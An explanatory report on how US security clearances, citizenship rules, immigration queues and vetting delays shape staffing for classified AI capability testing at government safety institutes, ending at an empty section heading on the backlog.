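# Security clearances and the staffing of government AI safety research

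## What a security clearance is and why some AI safety work needs one

A security clearance is a government's official decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, the formal term is eligibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) gives a total of about 4.2 million eligible people in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at the highest level. Most work for the Pentagon or its contractors. A much smaller group now needs clearances for the newer job of finding out how much an advanced AI system would help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

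Governments have set up bodies to do AI safety research. The US has a testing centre inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been called CAISSI since 2026. The US can also call on the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose staff go through a separate British vetting system. Some of the work at these places uses only public material, but some draws on classified information, and even an excellent machine-learning researcher can contribute little to that work until an agency has vetted them.

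### Levels, compartments and nuclear secrets

The US classifies information at three levels according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret. Only Secret and Top Secret matter for AI testing. Each agency sets the level of the information it owns, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies may differ in what they put at each level. Two agencies running similar tests on the same model could therefore require different clearances of their staff.

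*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as a designation that gives people with Top Secret clearances access to particular compartments. It is not a fourth clearance level. The material concerns intelligence sources and methods, and each clearance holder needs a further approval to see it. The combination is usually written "TS/SCI". Agencies can also restrict a single project as a special access program, which has its own conditions for access.

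Nuclear secrets have their own legal basis, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the Act's definition, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Other information becomes secret when an official decides that it should. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Restricted Data*, describes a common interpretation of the Act under which nuclear information is instead "born classified", even if no government agency created it. The Department of Energy has its own clearances for this material, Q and L, which roughly match Top Secret and Secret.

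### Suitability, eligibility and access

People who talk about "getting cleared" often run together three separate decisions.

One is suitability, which is whether someone should work for the federal government at all. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, an official fact sheet, describes a check on whether a person obeys the law, follows workplace rules and is loyal to the United States. Almost every post requires it, including posts that involve no secrets. Contractors' staff, and employees hired outside the ordinary competitive process, get a near-identical "fitness" decision. The adjudicator considers factors such as misconduct in earlier jobs, dishonesty, violence, and drug or alcohol problems without evidence of rehabilitation.

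*Executive Order 12968*, published in the Federal Register (1995), is the basis of the present clearance system. It separates eligibility for classified information from hiring decisions, so an agency can find a researcher suitable as an employee and still refuse the clearance.

The next step is access, which is permission to see particular information. Under the order, access requires eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need-to-know", meaning that the person needs this specific information to do an official job. Whoever already holds the information judges that need and must challenge requests that seem unfounded. So a tester with a Top Secret clearance at a civilian testing centre can see an intelligence agency's files only if someone at that agency agrees that the tester needs them. The order may also require employees who regularly need details of cryptographic systems,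 or especially sensitive nuclear design information, to file a financial disclosure report covering themselves, their spouse and their dependent children.

Sources use the term "clearance" slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service treats a clearance and eligibility as the same thing, whereas *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) describes eligibility as a finding that must come before the sponsoring agency grants a clearance. The distinction matters mainly when someone leaves a cleared job, because the clearance may go inactive while the eligibility stays valid for a set period.

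### From the post to continuous vetting

Before anyone applies for a post, an agency assesses how much harm its holder could do, first to public trust in government (the post's "risk") and then to national security (its "sensitivity"). These ratings determine the depth of the investigation into the applicant. The government is reducing the number of investigation tiers from five to three. The table, based on *Personnel Vetting Basics*, shows both sets of tiers.

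| Designation of the post | Possible damage to national security | Typical use | Old tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive, low risk | None | Ordinary posts | 1 | Low |
| Non-sensitive, moderate risk | None | Public trust posts | 2 | Moderate |
| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk | Significant or serious | Confidential, Secret, L | 3 | Moderate |
| Non-sensitive, high risk | None | Public trust posts | 4 | High |
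| Critical-sensitive or special-sensitive, high risk | Exceptionally grave or inestimable | Top Secret, SCI, Q, most special access programs | 5 | High |

The changeover is slow. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, records that in April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and that the rest have until the end of fiscal 2027. Because of the merger, "high risk" in official figures covers some public trust posts that involve no classified information, as well as Top Secret ones.

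Next, an employer has to sponsor the person. Individuals cannot apply or pay for a clearance themselves. A federal agency must start the process, normally after a conditional job offer. At a contractor, the company first decides that an employee needs classified access and tells the agency it works for, which then decides whether to go ahead. Executive Order 12968 requires agencies to keep the number of eligible people to the minimum and prohibits requests beyond actual requirements. An AI institute could not, for instance, clear fifty doctoral students in case it wanted them later. The order does allow for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need", so an institute that had already planned a classified test programme could probably begin vetting the people it had picked to work on it.

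The applicant then gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about places lived, jobs, foreign travel and close associates. The questionnaire for clearances has traditionally been Standard Form 86, but a simpler replacement has begun a limited rollout. According to Walsh and colleagues, the government expects applicants to answer in their own words, without help from AI tools. The sponsoring agency reviews the answers and runs quick checks on identity, citizenship, credit and criminal records. Some agencies then let the applicant start work under a preliminary determination, or grant an interim clearance, while the slower part of the process continues.

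The slower part is the background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts 95% of these investigations, for more than 100 agencies, according to its *Personnel Vetting*. Some agencies, including the FBI and the CIA, have authority to conduct some or all of their own. An investigator checks the questionnaire against records, may interview the applicant and people who know them, and writes up the findings. The depth of the investigation varies widely with the clearance level. In 2023, DCSA billed other agencies $420 for a typical Secret clearance investigation and $5,410 for a Top Secret one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

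An adjudicator, not the investigator, decides whether to grant the clearance. Adjudicators are trained federal employees who normally work for the sponsoring agency, though DCSA also adjudicates for the Pentagon. Some agencies, mostly in intelligence and law enforcement, also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. People who are cleared enter continuous vetting, in which automated checks look for new problems such as an arrest, suspicious financial activity or a terrorism link. They must also report certain changes in their lives and update the questionnaire every five years.

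Continuous vetting replaces the old practice of reinvestigating everyone every five or ten years. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The government's Performance Accountability Council put enrolment in continuous vetting at 78% for April to June 2026, and those not enrolled were in public trust and low-risk posts. This contradicts Walsh and colleagues, who write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now enrolled.

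### How an adjudicator decides

Adjudicators across the executive branch use a single set of criteria, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, for Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines apply to SCI and Restricted Data as well as to the ordinary levels, and the Department of Energy has updated its own access rules to match.

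SEAD 4 has thirteen guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each guideline explains the concern, then lists conditions that could disqualify someone and conditions that could mitigate the problem. Under the allegiance guideline, for example, association with people who advocate force to influence the government counts against an applicant. It may count for much less if the applicant did not know of the group's unlawful aims and cut ties after learning of them, or if the involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest.

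SEAD 4 requires a judgement about the "whole person" rather than a tally of the items on the lists. It gives nine factors for weighing conduct: how serious it was, the circumstances, how frequent and recent it was, the person's age at the time, whether they took part voluntarily, why they did it, whether they have since changed, whether it exposes them to pressure or coercion, and how likely it is to happen again. Very little disqualifies an applicant automatically, but concerns under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal. Deliberately false answers on the questionnaire can do more damage than whatever the applicant was hiding.

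An adjudicator may approve an applicant only when eligibility is "clearly consistent" with US interests, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." A borderline applicant should therefore expect to be refused. This caution is understandable, because wrongly approving someone could lose the government secrets it can't get back, which is worse than missing out on one employee.

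The nine factors don't include the applicant's skills or how badly the agency needs them, so a shortage of people who can both fine-tune a language model and understand weapons physics is irrelevant to the ordinary judgement. Scarcity can help only after that judgement has gone against the applicant, and only if someone senior is willing to approve an exception. SEAD 4 lets an adjudicator recommend approval despite a serious concern if the agency can manage the specific risk. The Congressional Research Service also lists a Pentagon waiver that the heads of its components may grant when the benefit of access outweighs the security concern.

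An applicant who is refused a clearance can contest the decision, mostly within the system that made it. SEAD 4 guarantees at least the review proceedings that Executive Order 12968 provides. Each agency adds its own procedures and deadlines, and an appeals board or an administrative judge usually decides. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out a separate review programme for contractors' staff. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts generally do not review the outcome. An employer that made the job conditional on a clearance may withdraw the offer.

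### Why testing an AI model can involve secrets

Testing a chatbot can require a security clearance even when the public can use the model, because testers often work with information that isn't public. This includes the test questions, the correct answers to compare against, intelligence about who might misuse the model and how, and sometimes the results.

This problem is most severe when testing whether AI models can help design nuclear weapons. To grade a model's answer about a step in weapon design, a tester needs a reference answer, which is Restricted Data. Testers without the right clearance can't tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, and those with it can't publish the grade, because confirming that a particular answer is right gives the answer away. The questions may also be revealing if they show which problems weapon designers find hard. On the "born classified" reading,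 a correct design detail would be Restricted Data even if it came from a commercial model trained on public text, so any test transcript containing one would have to be secured along with the reference answer.

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover biology, and much of the testing in that field can use published science. Secrecy usually becomes necessary when a test draws on intelligence about a specific threat. If an intelligence agency learned that a certain group was trying to grow a pathogen and kept failing at one stage, a test of whether a model would get the group past that stage would be far more informative than a general microbiology exam. It would also disclose what the agency knew, and perhaps how it found out, which is the kind of information that SCI exists to protect. The testers might therefore need TS/SCI even if every laboratory fact in the test were in a textbook.

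In cyber testing, both the questions and the results can be sensitive. A realistic task might use a software flaw that the government knows about and the vendor has not yet fixed, so anyone who obtained the task would learn about the flaw. A full set of results would show an adversary which model to use against which kind of target. The White House's June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* already directs agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities.

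Most other AI safety research does not involve classified information. Alignment research tries to make models reliably do what their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to work out how models function internally. Researchers in both fields usually work with model weights, training data and published methods. A company may guard some of these closely, but trade secrets are not classified information, and researchers can see them under a contract with the company. Such research would need a clearance only where it involved something the government had classified, such as a model trained on intelligence reports. In most agencies, Executive Order 12968 would forbid requesting a clearance without that need, although some agencies make eligibility a condition of every job.

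Inside government, SEAD 4 also governs "sensitive" posts, whose holders could harm national security even if they never see classified information. If an agency decides that an interpretability researcher's post is sensitive, perhaps because the researcher will handle unreleased models, that researcher is judged by the same thirteen guidelines as a colleague who grades the nuclear questions.

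## Who can be cleared: the citizenship rule and the AI research workforce

An adjudicator applies the thirteen guidelines only to applicants who are US citizens. Executive Order 12968 lets agencies grant eligibility "only to employees who are United States citizens" and who have gone through an investigation. A permanent resident (green card holder) does not qualify, even after decades in the country. The order defines "employee" to include consultants, contractors, subcontractors and grantees, so an agency cannot avoid the rule by having a company or a university employ the researcher.

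Separate rules limit whom the federal government may hire and pay, even for jobs that involve no secrets. They are easy to confuse with the clearance rule because both often exclude the same person. A German physicist who applied for a federal job grading AI models' answers to nuclear questions would face both. She would face only the clearance rule if she did that work for a contractor, and only the hiring rules if she did unclassified interpretability research inside a federal institute.

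### The limits on federal hiring

The archived guide *Employment of Non-Citizens*, from the government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), lists three hurdles for a non-citizen seeking an ordinary civil-service job: immigration law, a ban on paying certain non-citizens, and an executive order.

Executive Order 11935 restricts the "competitive service", the part of the civil service that fills posts by open competition, to US citizens and nationals. (Nationals who are not citizens are mostly people from American Samoa.) The matching regulation, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 5. Administrative Personnel § 5.7.3 Citizenship* (2025), lets OPM authorise exceptions in specific cases or for temporary appointments. According to OPM's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply?*, agencies use these exceptions rarely, when no qualified citizen is available.

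Agencies fill other posts through the "excepted service", outside the usual competition, and often hire specialists this way. The executive order does not cover these posts. The Department of Commerce (2023), CAISI's parent department, tells its managers that they may employ non-citizens in the excepted service if immigration law, the pay ban and any restrictions specific to the unit all permit it.

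The pay ban is therefore often the rule that matters. Congress renews it each year in the spending acts, and it covers federal employees stationed in the continental United States. The text for fiscal 2026 that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in January allowed agencies to pay four groups:

- citizens;
- permanent residents who are seeking citizenship;
- refugees and people with asylum who have declared that they intend to become permanent residents and then citizens;
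- others who owe allegiance to the United States.

A researcher on a temporary work visa is in none of these groups. The exemptions cover people such as temporary translators, emergency field staff for up to 60 days, and foreign wildland firefighters for up to 120 days. Congress completed the spending package in early February, and Compliance Alliance's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) lists the general government appropriations among the package's contents. A separate statute exempts the Defense Department from bans of this kind, so the hiring barrier, unlike the clearance barrier, varies by agency.

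The pay ban may become stricter. The White House's *General Provisions Government-Wide* (2026) proposes wording for fiscal 2027 that drops permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum from the groups agencies may pay, leaving only citizens and others who owe allegiance to the United States. Agencies could not pay a newly hired green-card holder, even one close to citizenship, but people already employed when the act took effect could stay.

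CAISSI already goes beyond the 2026 text. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, states that "Employment at CAISSI requires U.S. citizenship." The condition applies to every team, including the one that studies how attackers hijack AI agents, even though a researcher could do much of that work with public models and no secrets. The table shows the result by citizenship and immigration status.

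| Status | Clearance | Competitive service | Federal salary, 2026 text | Job at CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, including naturalised and dual citizens | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident seeking citizenship | No | Rare exceptions | Yes | No |
| Refugee or person with asylum who has made the declaration | No | Rare exceptions | Yes | No |
| Worker on a temporary visa | No | Rare exceptions | No, in most agencies | No |

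Non-citizens have also been able to work in NIST's laboratories as visiting associates, who are not federal employees. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports roughly 4,100 associates at NIST's two campuses, compared with about 3,400 employees. NIST researchers estimate that several hundred people in the combined workforce are not US citizens.

In February 2026 these researchers heard that NIST would limit non-citizens to three years, counted retroactively, and they understood that the limit would also cover green-card holders. Reviews were to start with people from six countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and reach Australians, Canadians, New Zealanders and Britons by the end of the year. It is unclear how firm the policy was. Managers told staff later that month that the decisions were not final, and NIST told the Boulder Reporting Lab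 that it was still developing the criteria. However, the outlet's sources said that some international scientists' agreements were already being revised. The outlet also reported that the nominee to lead NIST said at a Senate hearing on 5 March that he knew of no such policy.

### Naturalised and dual citizens

Under Executive Order 12968, someone naturalized last week is as eligible for consideration as someone born a citizen. The order also states that the government does not discriminate by national origin when it grants access to classified information.

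Dual citizens are eligible too. Under SEAD 4's foreign preference guideline, a second citizenship does not disqualify anyone unless it conflicts with US interests or the person tries to conceal it. Adjudicators are likely to care more about how the applicant has used it. Failing to disclose a foreign passport counts against an applicant, as does entering or leaving the United States on one. It helps if the second citizenship came from the applicant's parents or place of birth and the applicant did not seek it out.

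Whether a naturalised American is a dual citizen also depends on the other country's law. Canada lets its citizens keep their citizenship when they naturalise elsewhere, so a Canadian who becomes an American will normally be a dual citizen. Indian and Chinese citizens generally lose their nationality when they take another. A naturalised researcher from Bangalore may therefore hold only US citizenship and raise no question of foreign preference. Adjudicators would still consider parents and siblings in Bangalore under the separate guideline on foreign influence.

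### The exception for non-citizens

A non-citizen can sometimes see classified information under a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that an LAA is not a clearance. An LAA covers one programme or project, and DCSA cancels it when that work ends. If the holder sees information outside its scope, DCSA treats that information as compromised.

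Section 2.6 of Executive Order 12968 lets agencies give non-citizens limited access to classified information if there are "compelling reasons" connected with the agency's mission and the person has special expertise. The person can see nothing more sensitive than what the United States would release to their country of citizenship, so a Briton could in principle see more than a Brazilian with the same skills. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. An agency head or a designated senior official can make exceptions to these conditions, but only to further "substantial national security interests".

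The Defense Department adds conditions for its own work. According to a departmental checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), a non-citizen must have an unusual skill that the department urgently needs, must not represent a foreign government, and can be given access only if no cleared or clearable citizen is available. Access can go no higher than Secret, and none is granted while the application is pending.

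At a contractor, the application takes several steps:

1. The company gets a written ruling from a disclosure official that the information can go to this foreign national, or else an export licence approved by the State Department.
2. The programme executive officer responsible for the contract, or an official of equivalent rank, endorses the request. This is the sponsorship that counts, since the company cannot proceed on its own account.
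3. DCSA receives the request with proof of citizenship. Before it grants the authorisation, it also needs a technology control plan, a document that sets out how the company will keep the person away from everything else.
4. If DCSA approves the application, the company's security officer starts the questionnaire and requests a Tier 5 investigation, the kind normally used for Top Secret.

So the government does its most thorough investigation to give someone access to a small part of what a Secret clearance would cover. DCSA's guidance does not include the number of people granted this access. The Defense checklist describes the circumstances as "rare", which fits the conditions for granting it.

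The exception is a poor fit for most classified AI evaluation. The federal regulation on industrial security excludes Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence information and communications-security material from LAAs. An LAA holder therefore cannot grade a model's answers on nuclear weapon design or work on a biology test built on intelligence about a particular group. Access to information supplied by an allied government requires that government's written consent. The single-project limit is also awkward, because evaluators test one model after another and often reuse what they learned on the last one.

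Some cyber work might qualify for an LAA. Suppose a contractor were building a Secret-level test of whether models can attack industrial control systems, and one of the few people who understood a certain controller was Canadian. An LAA could make sense if the information was releasable to Canada and the project had a clear end. The contractor would still have to show that no clearable American could do the job, which is difficult when a less expert American is available and would be good enough.

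### How many AI researchers are not citizens

The citizenship rule matters to AI testing because clearly many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. The best-known statistics, however, mostly measure something other than citizenship.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The article does not explain how the center defined "leading" or collected the data. The figure includes naturalised Americans, who can apply for clearances, and US-born citizens who studied abroad. Almost everyone without US citizenship was born abroad, so the non-citizen share of these researchers is unlikely to exceed 70% and may be well below it.

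The same article cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, a think tank project that classifies researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by the country of their first degree. Just Security reports that 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took that degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. An earlier edition of the tracker, based on NeurIPS 2022 papers, also gave 38%, but for top researchers working at US institutions, so the article may have applied the figure to the wrong group. Either way, a first degree is a weak guide to citizenship. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in 2003 may have been a US citizen for years, and an Indian citizen with a first degree from MIT counts as American-educated.

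In recent years, more than half of US doctorates in computer and information sciences have gone to people on temporary visas, according to the National Science Foundation's Survey of Earned Doctorates, which is sent each year to everyone completing a research doctorate at a US university. The share of graduates who could not hold a clearance is somewhat higher, because the survey usually groups permanent residents with citizens. These figures record status at graduation, after which some graduates leave the country and many of those who stay will eventually naturalise.

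None of these sources counts AI safety researchers separately, and it would be a mistake to apply the 70% figure to them. Safety research is a small field with its own recruitment patterns, and nobody could infer its mix of nationalities from conference papers on machine learning in general. The doctorate figures support a narrower claim, that an agency recruiting new computer-science PhDs for classified work has to rule out more than half of them at the start.

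### From arrival to citizenship

How long those graduates stay ineligible depends a great deal on where they were born. For example, a researcher born in Canada and another born in India might arrive on the same day with H-1B visas, which are temporary work visas sponsored by an employer. Both might have doctorates, and both employers might apply for permanent residence for them in the second employment-based category (EB-2), which covers people with advanced degrees.

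US law caps the number of these green cards each year and generally limits each country's natives to 7% of the total. The limit is based on country of birth, so an Indian-born researcher who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Indian queue. The State Department publishes cut-off dates every month, and only applicants who joined the queue before the date for their country can receive a green card. In October 2025 the EB-2 date was 1 December 2023 for Canada and most other countries, and 1 April 2013 for India.

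The table estimates the wait from those dates. It assumes that each employer applies one year after the researcher arrives, and that the final decisions on permanent residence and citizenship take half a year each. The half-year allowances are rough, but they are the same for both people.

| Stage | Born in Canada | Born in India |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to the employer's application | 1 year | 1 year |
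| Wait in the queue | about 2 years | about 12.5 years |
| Decision on permanent residence | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Residence required before naturalisation | 5 years | 5 years |
| Decision on citizenship and the oath | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Total | about 9 years | about 19.5 years |

If both arrived in 2026, the Canadian-born researcher could apply for a cleared job in about 2035, and the Indian-born one in about 2046. The second date is probably optimistic, because it is based on how long people now reaching the front of the Indian queue have waited, and far more people have joined behind them than the annual limit can accommodate. The cut-off dates also move unpredictably, and sometimes go backwards. An H-1B visa normally lasts at most six years, but someone in this queue can keep extending it, so the Indian-born researcher could spend the whole time working legally in American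 AI.

Strong researchers may qualify for a faster route, the first employment-based category (EB-1), which is for people with extraordinary ability and for outstanding professors and researchers. A good publication record can be enough. In October 2025 there was no EB-1 queue for people born in Canada, and the cut-off for people born in India was February 2022. On the same assumptions, the totals fall to about seven years for the Canadian-born researcher and ten and a half for the Indian-born one. A researcher married to a US citizen does not have to queue and can usually naturalise after three years of permanent residence instead of five. An Indian-born researcher married to someone born in Canada can wait in the Canadian queue.

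Many foreign researchers first arrive as students, and time on a student visa does not count towards the five years of residence required for citizenship. A student who came from India at 22, finished a doctorate at 28 and then took the EB-2 route would be in their late forties before any agency could start on a clearance. An institute that needs to test the models of the next few years therefore cannot use foreign graduates of today's doctoral programmes for classified work, even if vetting becomes faster.

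### Whether citizenship is a sensible test

The argument from allegiance is that foreign citizens owe legal duties to their own state, which some states enforce in ways that could conflict with the duties of a clearance holder. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even an honest Chinese researcher in California could face a demand from Beijing that Chinese law obliges them to meet. Naturalisation usually ends that obligation, at least in law.

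The United States may be unable to prosecute a foreign national who leaks secrets and then goes home, since many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. This only partly supports the citizenship rule, because US citizens can also flee. Edward Snowden was a US citizen when he copied National Security Agency files, and he has lived in Russia, out of reach of American courts, since 2013.

The difficulty of vetting people seems to me more important than where they could be prosecuted, but citizenship is an imperfect guide to that difficulty.

 

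Investigators cannot easily interview neighbours in Shanghai or trust the police records there. They face the same problem with an American citizen who grew up in Shanghai, but that citizen is eligible for a clearance. A permanent resident is not eligible, even after fifteen years in California and with a full set of American records. Allied governments can sometimes vouch for people whose backgrounds are hard for American investigators to check. For NATO contracts, DCSA already accepts foreign clearances, confirming through official channels that the person's own government has cleared them.

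The objection that citizenship is a crude measure of risk rests mainly on these mismatches. A researcher can apply for clearance after taking the citizenship oath, even though their friends, relatives and bank accounts are the same as the day before. Just Security, writing about company laboratories and export controls, argues for judging people by their "contacts and conduct" instead. Under those controls, showing restricted technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The article cites a provision in the arms export rules under which nationality alone does not bar access to certain defence material. Employers can screen people for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The article proposes matching the depth of screening to the level of access,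 with basic checks for most staff and something close to SEAD 4 for those who could copy a model's weights.

The article acknowledges a limit to its proposal. The arms export rules have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so companies would probably have to exclude them, even those whose contacts raise no concerns, from tests designed to get weapons-related answers from a model. These are the tests closest to classified government work. A defender of the citizenship rule can also reply that it is only a first filter, that it costs almost nothing to apply, and that everyone who passes is then assessed individually. Comparing how often citizens and non-citizens have spied would not settle the dispute, because so few non-citizens have had classified access.

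Blunt nationality rules can disrupt work when many of the people doing it are foreign. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

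A middle course would be to base the rule on particular countries. Congress took this approach for the nuclear weapons laboratories. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) describes a provision that keeps citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of non-public areas. For clearances, the equivalent would be to let long-resident citizens of close allies apply at Secret level, with their home governments helping to check their past. The case for this is reasonable, but it is much weaker for Restricted Data and SCI, where one leak could do lasting harm and the government often withholds the information even from allies.

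Changing the clearance rule alone would not let CAISSI hire non-citizens, because its hiring condition would still exclude them. Dropping that condition for unclassified posts would be a smaller step. It would not change who can see classified information, and under the 2026 pay rules it could open those posts to permanent residents already on their way to citizenship. Cleared citizens who now spend part of their time on unclassified tests could then move to classified ones.

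## How long the investigation and the decision take

A US citizen who applies for a Top Secret clearance in 2026 can expect to wait about five to eight months for a decision. The lower figure is a government-wide projection that excludes the slowest tenth of cases, while the higher is an average of all cases for contractors' staff. Many applicants start some work earlier under a preliminary determination, but the determination alone does not give them access to classified information.

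Officials divide the wait into initiation, investigation and adjudication. Initiation ends when the sponsoring agency sends off the applicant's questionnaire. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) defines the overall measure, end-to-end time, as the time from when an agency starts collecting the applicant's information to when the decision appears in a government database.

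### The latest official figures

The latest quarterly report from the Performance Accountability Council covers April to June 2026, the third quarter of the government's fiscal year. It gives these averages, in days, for DCSA investigations. The council began publishing averages for all cases only this year.

| | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
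| Top Secret level, fastest 90% | 157 | 108 | 90 | 67 | 80 |
| Top Secret level, all cases | – | – | 108 | 82 | 45 |
| Secret level, fastest 90% | 68 | 59 | 51 | 49 | 40 |
| Secret level, all cases | – | – | 61 | 57 | 15 |

The council projects that the fastest 90% of cases will take up to 146 days from end to end at Top Secret level and 82 at Secret level, against goals of 75 and 40 days. It has to project the times because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which collects the data from agencies across the government, runs about three months behind.

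The figure of 148 days for January to March may not be a measurement either. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, points out that the council's previous report gave 148 and 85 days as projections for that quarter. The new report has the same two numbers. If they are right, Top Secret end-to-end time fell by 57 days in one quarter, from 205 to 148, while DCSA's average investigation got only 18 days shorter. Adjudicators, or agencies that do their own investigations, may also have sped up, but the last figure that is clearly a measurement is 205 days, for October to December 2025.

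The council's 2026 figures do not break down the end-to-end time by phase. The next table therefore uses an older government-wide breakdown that Jones took from the council's data, along with DCSA's 2026 figures for contractors' staff, which the job site ClearanceJobs reported. All figures are averages, in days.

| | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, whole government, fastest 90%, Jul–Sep 2025 | 12 | 168 | 40 | 220 |
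| Government goal | 5 | 45 | 15 | 75 |
| Top Secret, contractors' staff, all cases, 2026 | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret, contractors' staff, all cases, 2026 | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

(The goals for the phases add up to 65 days, so the overall goal leaves ten days to spare.)

In the summer of 2025, the investigation took about three-quarters of the total time. DCSA has since cut its average time for Top Secret-level investigations by more than half, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. For contractors' staff, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation.

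### How the choice of average changes the answer

Congress established the fastest-90% measure in 2004. It stops a few very unusual cases from distorting the average, but it also hides how long those cases take. The two averages for April to June make it possible to work this out. If the fastest nine-tenths of Top Secret-level investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, the slowest tenth averaged

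(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days.

Roughly the slowest tenth of investigations take about seven months on average, though rounding in the published figures could move this by about ten days either way. Adjudication takes additional time. An institute that recruited five testers would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one of these slow cases, assuming that its recruits were typical applicants and their cases were independent. Researchers who have studied or worked abroad are probably more likely than average to be in the slowest tenth.

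Whether DCSA is meeting its goals also depends on the measure. Over the same three months, it took 67 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases, within its goal of 80, but 82 days for all Top Secret cases, nearly double its goal of 45.

Comparing headline figures from successive reports can also mislead. In its previous report, the Performance Accountability Council announced that Top Secret-level investigations were averaging 57 days "by the end of the quarter", the fastest in over a decade. The new report gives 90 days for that quarter. The 57 probably covers only the last weeks of the quarter, whereas the 90 covers all of it. The headline figures therefore suggest that investigations slowed from 57 to 67 days, while the quarterly averages show them speeding up from 90 to 67. Both could be true if investigations were fastest in March and then slowed a little as new cases came in.

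No law now sets a deadline. Jones notes that Congress repealed the old 60-day standard in December 2023 and that its replacement does not specify a number of days. Even the old standard applied only "to the extent practical" and did not guarantee any individual a decision within 60 days.

### Why contractors' staff wait longer

DCSA presents separate figures for contractors' staff to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials meet representatives of the companies that do classified work. The latest Top Secret figure for contractors' staff is 243 days, compared with a government-wide projection of 146.

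The investigation accounts for about 30 days of that 97-day difference. Counting every case instead of the fastest 90% adds 15 days, raising DCSA's overall average from 67 to 82. The other 15 days reflect longer investigations for contractors' staff, which average 97 days across all cases. The remaining 67 days or so must come from initiation and adjudication, mostly adjudication. This calculation is rough because the 146-day figure includes agencies that do their own investigations, and DCSA's averages exclude them.

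Adjudications for contractors slowed partly because DCSA had sped up its investigations. According to the minutes of NISPPAC's March 2026 meeting, a DCSA official explained that working through the investigation backlog had sent a large number of finished cases to the adjudicators, who had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases (NISPPAC 2026). She said staff were quickly closing new cases with no issues to resolve, and she expected a significant improvement by the next quarter.

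The later figure of 126 days does not show that improvement, but it may overstate the delay for someone applying now. If the average covers cases closed during the period, closing old ones raises it even while new cases move faster. DCSA had also changed its method by then. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret in October to December 2025, but only for the fastest 90% of cases, so the rise from 227 to 243 days does not prove that the wait got longer. It is clearer that adjudication's share of the total grew. In the 2025 data from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025), Top Secret totals ranged from 239 to 249 days, and the investigation was always the longer phase.

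The delay depends on which agency decides the case. DCSA adjudicates for contractors as well as the Pentagon, so someone who tests models for a contractor may join its queue. A federal employee doing the same tests at a civilian centre would normally avoid that queue, but could still wait a long time because a small agency may have few adjudicators.

### The backlog and its return

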